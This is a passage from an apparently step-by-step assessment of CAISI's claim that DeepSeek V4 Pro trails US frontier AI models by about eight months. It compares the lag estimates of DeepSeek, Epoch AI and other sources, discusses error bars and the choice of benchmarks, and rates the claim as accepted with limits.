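Outside evidence supports CAISI here. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8–10 months on private ones and 4–6 months on public ones. The researchers, who run the WeirdML benchmark, suspect the public gap is smaller because developers of open models filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly or tune their models to public tests. They also note that outside hosting services can degrade open models and that OpenAI has had access to most FrontierMath problems, both of which would exaggerate the private gap. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro itself.

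Because PortBench is private, readers cannot inspect it for the faults that audits have found in other coding benchmarks. CAISI could keep the test questions secret and still release each model's pass or fail on every task, with each task identified only by an anonymous number. Readers could then recompute the scores.

### Step 8: What the error bars include

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score as 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5's as 1,260 ± 28, with 95% confidence. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points, which puts the odds ratio between about 11 and 18. At a rate of 43 to 54 points a month, an error of 28 points equals only two to three weeks of progress.

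Those intervals probably leave out the main source of uncertainty, which is the choice of benchmarks. Removing just the hacking benchmark reduced GPT-5.5's average lead by almost a quarter, while 40 points is less than a tenth of 460. The May page does not explain how CAISI calculated its intervals.

A NIST publication from February, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the expected score on a wider population of similar questions. NIST found that the two require different methods to quantify uncertainty. Someone who reads the chart as a measure of general ability needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy, and even that would not cover a different choice of fields.

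### Step 9: Other estimates of the lag

DeepSeek's own estimate is less optimistic than CAISI's summary implies. CAISI writes that DeepSeek's data put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But according to DeepSeek's technical report, as quoted by Willison, the model falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The fair comparison is therefore between a lag of 8 months and DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months.

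| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro with the best models | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro with the US frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models with best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
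| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

These six measurements are not independent, because several use Epoch AI's data and CAISI's suite includes some of the same benchmarks. The four-month estimate describes other open models, because Epoch AI's list for that estimate has no ECI score for V4 Pro.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each source counts months. Epoch AI takes the best open model on each day and looks for the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. An open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled datasets. If Epoch AI instead requires the open model to have a higher central estimate, the lag rises from four months to six.

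For example, suppose V4 Pro is exactly as capable as GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of 8.5 months. But no model was clearly better than GPT-5 on the ECI until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, and counting from that date gives a lag of only 5.2 months. The first method measures how long ago US developers reached V4 Pro's level, and the second measures how long ago they clearly passed it.

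The two organisations agree more closely about the size of the gap. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points between the best open and closed models, which it compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI places GPT-5 level with V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 at the top of its table. At the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for frontier reasoning models, 8 points equal about 7 months. Epoch AI adds that it may underestimate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

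The Decoder objects that Artificial Analysis' index shows a roughly constant gap, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The index is evidence against a widening gap, but not against a lag of 8 months. CAISI, a US government body that compares US and Chinese products, does have an institutional interest. DeepSeek, which chose the benchmarks in its own report, has one too. These interests are a reason to check the data more carefully, but some of the data needed to do so are missing.

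Some China specialists think the real gap is larger. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says V4 feels further behind than DeepSeek admits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes a gap of 3 to 6 months as broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months.

All of these estimates use release dates, which may understate how far behind Chinese developers are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that the Chinese company Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often wait months. If so, Chinese developers are further behind in finishing models than in releasing them. The lag in release dates is enough for a customer choosing a model, but a government estimating how soon a rival could build something needs the lag in completion dates.

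### The July chart of GLM-5.2

CAISI's next chart of this kind deals with some of these problems. CAISI evaluated Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on 15 benchmarks and again used 35 models. The chart shows 95% intervals around the points, as the May chart did, and adds shaded 95% bands around the trend lines. Readers can use the bands to test claims about slopes, because a straight trend that leaves the band at any date is inconsistent with the data at that confidence level.

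The report also defines a frontier model as one with a higher estimated ability than any earlier model from the same country. Both lines start with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. The bands still depend on the assumptions that progress follows a straight line and that the benchmarks are the right ones.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2 but did not state a lag in months. GPT-5.2 was released on 11 December 2025 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so the implied lag is about six months. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of just over four months.

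The two charts use different tests and different rules for including models, so they do not show that China gained two months on the US. The July results drop ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests behind V4 Pro's large gap, and add a new hacking test. The July caption no longer limits the chart to publicly released models, and the results include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

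The two Chinese models have very close scores. GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro on six of their eight shared benchmarks, but by only one to two points on five and by seven on the sixth, the hacking challenges. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a US model four months newer than GPT-5. Either the July suite would also place V4 Pro closer to the frontier, or small differences in score can move the match by months. CAISI could settle this by publishing V4 Pro's score from the July fit.

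Small settings can also affect scores substantially. In the July report, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### Step 10: The verdict

The last step converts each doubt into months.

| Doubt | Possible effect on the 8.5-month lag |
|---|---|
| Statistical error in V4 Pro's score | 2–3 weeks either way |
| Looking forward to when Chinese models match GPT-5.5 | About 2 months longer |
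| Counting from when US models passed GPT-5's level | About 3 months shorter |
| Leaving out the three benchmarks with the largest gaps | Up to 6 months shorter |

None of the faults changes which model is ahead. The last row is an extreme case because it removes the tests that best separate strong models, but V4 Pro would still be behind GPT-5.5. DeepSeek also says in its own report that V4 Pro trails the frontier.

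The verdict is *accepted with limits*. CAISI gives good reason to believe that V4 Pro performed about as well on CAISI's tests as GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. Anyone who quotes the 8-month gap should add that it applies to CAISI's benchmarks and counts from the first US model at that level. Other defensible choices give gaps of about 4 to 10 months.

Two narrower claims are *not checkable*. Readers can't verify the exact scores until CAISI releases results for each task. They also can't verify from the May chart that the gap is widening, because the chart came without published slopes or bands around its trend lines.
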